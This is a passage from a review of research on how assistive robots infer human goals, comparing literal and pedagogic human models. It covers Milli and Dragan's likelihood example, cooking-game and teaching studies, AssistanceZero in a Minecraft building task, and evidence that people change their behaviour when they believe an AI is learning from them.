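| Goal B, first model | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Goal B, second model | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The predictive likelihood is the probability a model gives to all nine actions, given the goals. It is (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, or about 0.0033, for the first model and (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008, for the second. The first model's likelihood is four times as high.

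The inferential likelihood is the probability a robot gives to all nine goals after seeing the actions, if it uses the model in Bayes' rule and starts with an even belief. Actions 1 and 3 reveal the goal with certainty under both models, so only the three observations of action 2 matter. The first model gives each goal a probability of 1/2 after action 2, for a total of (1/2)³ = 0.125. The second gives A a probability of 1/3 and B a probability of 2/3. Action 2 came from A once and from B twice, so the total is (1/3)(2/3)² ≈ 0.148. The second model is better at inferring the goals. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would give 0.099 and reverse the conclusion. With the correct exponent, the example works.)

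Bayes' rule shows where the two scores come apart. For a model m, an action a and a prior P,

m(a | θ) = m(θ | a) × m(a) / P(θ).

The left side measures prediction, and m(θ | a) measures inference. The only other factor that depends on the model is m(a), the overall probability it assigns to the action. A model can score well on prediction by getting m(a) right, but this doesn't help the robot infer the goal from an action it has seen.

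The example also depends on a wrong prior. The robot starts out treating A and B as equally likely, but B is the goal in six of the nine observations. The first model matches the frequencies in the data exactly, and with a prior of 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B it would score 0.148, against 0.128 for the second. A perfect human model with the right prior would therefore avoid this problem. When both models are wrong, though, the one that predicts people's behaviour better can still be worse at inferring their goals, even with the right prior. For instance, a model might predict very accurately how often people loop, whatever their goal, but only roughly which colours they loop over.

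A designer should therefore test a human model by how well a robot infers goals with it. Milli and Dragan point out that fitting the model directly for goal inference is harder, because the score for each observation involves a sum over all possible goals.

### A pilot with robots that act

In the tile experiment, nobody acted on the demonstrations while the participant was giving them. Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot of their cooking game in which a virtual robot cooked alongside the participant. The game had three ingredients and two to five recipes. Each player had two moves, so the participant could not finish a meal alone. Twelve people each played four games with a pragmatic robot and four with a literal one.

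Over all games, the pragmatic robot's advantage was not significant (p = 0.08). The two robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, but the pragmatic robot did significantly better with five. This is plausible, because with more recipes the robot has more to learn in the same two moves. But each person played only one five-recipe game with each robot, so the significant result is based on 12 games per robot.

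Participants also rated the pragmatic robot higher on every scale, including trust and capability, and nine of the twelve found it easier to work with.

The researchers had told the participants which robot was a "student" that expected them to teach and which was an "observer" that would learn by watching. The pilot therefore tested something close to the favourable case in the previous section, where the human knows what kind of robot she has. Ten of the twelve participants also had a technical background. The pilot provides little evidence about first-time users who get no explanation.

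Many participants nevertheless said they had behaved similarly with both robots. One said she had picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible with either robot. If most people did this, they were teaching the literal robot too, and the pragmatic robot made better use of their teaching.

The game's simplicity may also explain why the pragmatic robot did better here than on the tile recordings. With two moves and three ingredients, there are few ways to teach, so a person who tries will often choose the one the robot expects. A person walking across a grid can teach in many more ways that the robot's model does not cover.

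### What teachers know about the robot

A person who wants to teach a robot may do it badly because she has a wrong idea of what the robot already believes. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, tested this with 101 people who taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. In each round, the participant built two arrangements and marked one as better. After every two rounds, a simulated second teacher taught the robot for two rounds that the participant could not see.

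In some blocks of the experiment, the robot began each of the participant's rounds by showing something it had learned, chosen either to summarise its own belief or to correct what the participant probably believed about it. Corrections led to better final learning than no statements (a standardised difference of 0.30) or summaries (0.24). These effects are small, and part of the improvement did not come from the participants' own teaching. In the rounds where participants did the teaching, corrections were better than no statements but not significantly better than summaries.

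In the same paper's simulations, a robot that chose its own questions needed about 1.6 rounds for each dimension of the reward function. A teacher who always knew the robot's belief needed about 0.8, because she could pick comparisons that ruled out more than half of the remaining possibilities. Four teachers who took turns without seeing each other's lessons needed about 1.1, and some of their lessons repeated what the robot already knew.

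Teachers can also choose poor examples. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) had people teach a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards, such as red cards in one bin and blue in the other. A good teacher also shows cards that eliminate rival rules, such as rules about shape. The researchers expected people to stick to cards that resemble the rule, so they designed a learner that looks for this habit and responds to it. If the learner infers that the teacher is trying to show that the rule is about shape, it might reply that it understands this but that the rule could still be about fill. In data from 30 participants, this learner received significantly more informative cards than learners that did not model the teacher's beliefs.

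This matters for a pragmatic robot because it draws conclusions from what the human did not do. If she leaves out a useful card because she did not think of it, a robot that expects well-chosen examples may conclude that she left it out on purpose.

Both studies improve the human's teaching and leave the robot's interpretation of each example fairly simple, which is the direction Milli and Dragan recommend. Training people is another way to improve their teaching. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) taught novices how to demonstrate a movement skill with only eight demonstrations. Robot learning improved by 89% on that skill and by 70% on skills the novices had not practised. This is more encouraging than the mixed result of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues.

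### Learning the human model from recordings

A designer can also learn a model of the human from recordings of people instead of choosing between a literal and a pedagogic one. Laidlaw and colleagues did this for their Minecraft game, in which a human and a robot build a house from a plan that only the human can see. The building site is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each position holds one of ten block types, including air. The pair earns 1 point for every change that brings the site closer to the plan and loses 1 for every change that takes it further away.

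The recordings covered 18 sessions with five people, who saw the planned house as a transparent outline. The person built alone in half of the sessions, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the outline. The table compares four of the eight human models with real people. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on sessions with a helper.

| Human model | Prediction error | House built alone after 10 minutes |
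|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (PPO) | 12.24 | 99% |
| Maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 6.52 | 100% |
| Imitates all recordings | 1.99 | 41% |
| Imitates all recordings and plans ahead | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The first model, which approximates a literal, Boltzmann-rational human, predicts people's moves worst and builds much faster than they do. The pure imitator predicts individual moves best but builds too slowly, probably because its small errors add up over a session. The fourth model uses a tree search to look for good moves and favours those to which the imitator assigns high probability. It is slightly less accurate than the imitator but builds at about a human pace. Laidlaw and colleagues chose it to train their final robot.

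AssistanceZero uses the human model to generate practice. The robot plays many games with the simulated human, and after each batch of games, the designer's program tells its neural network what the house was and what the human did. The network learns to predict both from the history of play. To choose an action, the robot then searches ahead:

1. It tries out one of its own actions in the simulation.
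2. It draws the human's next action from the network's prediction.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the houses the network considers possible.
4. It repeats these steps from the resulting position, and after many such simulations it favours the action that the search tried most often.

The robot needs no explicit rule for interpreting the human. If the simulated human outlines a foundation before digging it, the network learns to infer the foundation from the outline. Any teaching habits in the recordings can shape the robot's inferences in the same way. This part of the training also directly rewards inferring the goal correctly, which Milli and Dragan's example suggests is the right target. But the humans in it are simulated, so it can still mislead the robot about real ones.

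Sixteen people then tested the result. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with a robot that imitated human helpers, and with an expert human. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitating robot's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants especially liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would often remove the other wrong ones.

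This is good evidence that a robot that plans with a learned human model can help real people, even in a very large game. The study did not include a robot trained with a reward-maximising human, so it does not measure how much of the benefit came from the better model.

### People who adapt to the robot

The simulated human, a learned model, reacts to what the robot does during a game. If the robot misplaces a block, the simulated human may remove it, as people did in the recordings. But none of the recorded people had played with the finished robot. A user who discovers that the robot generalises from corrections might start to break a single block and wait for the robot to remove the rest. The simulated human would never pick up this habit, because its policy is fixed.

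The recordings suggest that having a helper may change people's moves only slightly. An imitator trained only on people building alone predicted the moves of people with a helper almost as well as one trained only on sessions with a helper (errors of 2.15 and 2.06). Training on both kinds of session reduced the error to 1.99, so the amount of data seems to have mattered more than whether a helper was present. This is reassuring for most moves, but less so for corrections, which may be rare enough to barely affect the average error and still give the robot a lot of information. The helper was also human, and people may adapt differently to a machine.

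There is evidence that people adapt to how a robot appears to learn. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of them, the robot learned nothing, but its gaze and scripted responses made it seem to be learning. People still exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing to help it. The review is small and not presented as systematic, but it suggests that a designer can turn a literal human into a pedagogic one, or the reverse, by changing the robot's visible behaviour.

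Just telling people that a machine is learning from them can have a similar effect. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. People who believed their choices would train an AI were more willing to lose money to insist on a fair share. A robot that read their choices literally would infer a stronger preference for fairness than the same people show when nothing is learning from them. Whether that inference is mistaken depends on which behaviour better reflects what they want.

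According to WashU, the researchers' university, the change persisted after participants learned that their choices no longer trained the AI. A robot therefore can't assume that people stop teaching as soon as they have no reason to. The participants' motives are also unclear. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, cautions in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that they may not have been thinking about future consequences.

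If people adapt to the robot, the recordings depend on which robot the designer used to collect them. In the block game with b = 0.2, people who work with the literal robot have no reason to start teaching, while people used to the pragmatic robot teach and earn more. Each set of recordings favors the robot used to collect it, and collecting more of the same kind would not reveal the alternative. To find the better pair, the designer would have to give people a different robot and time to get used to it before recording them again.
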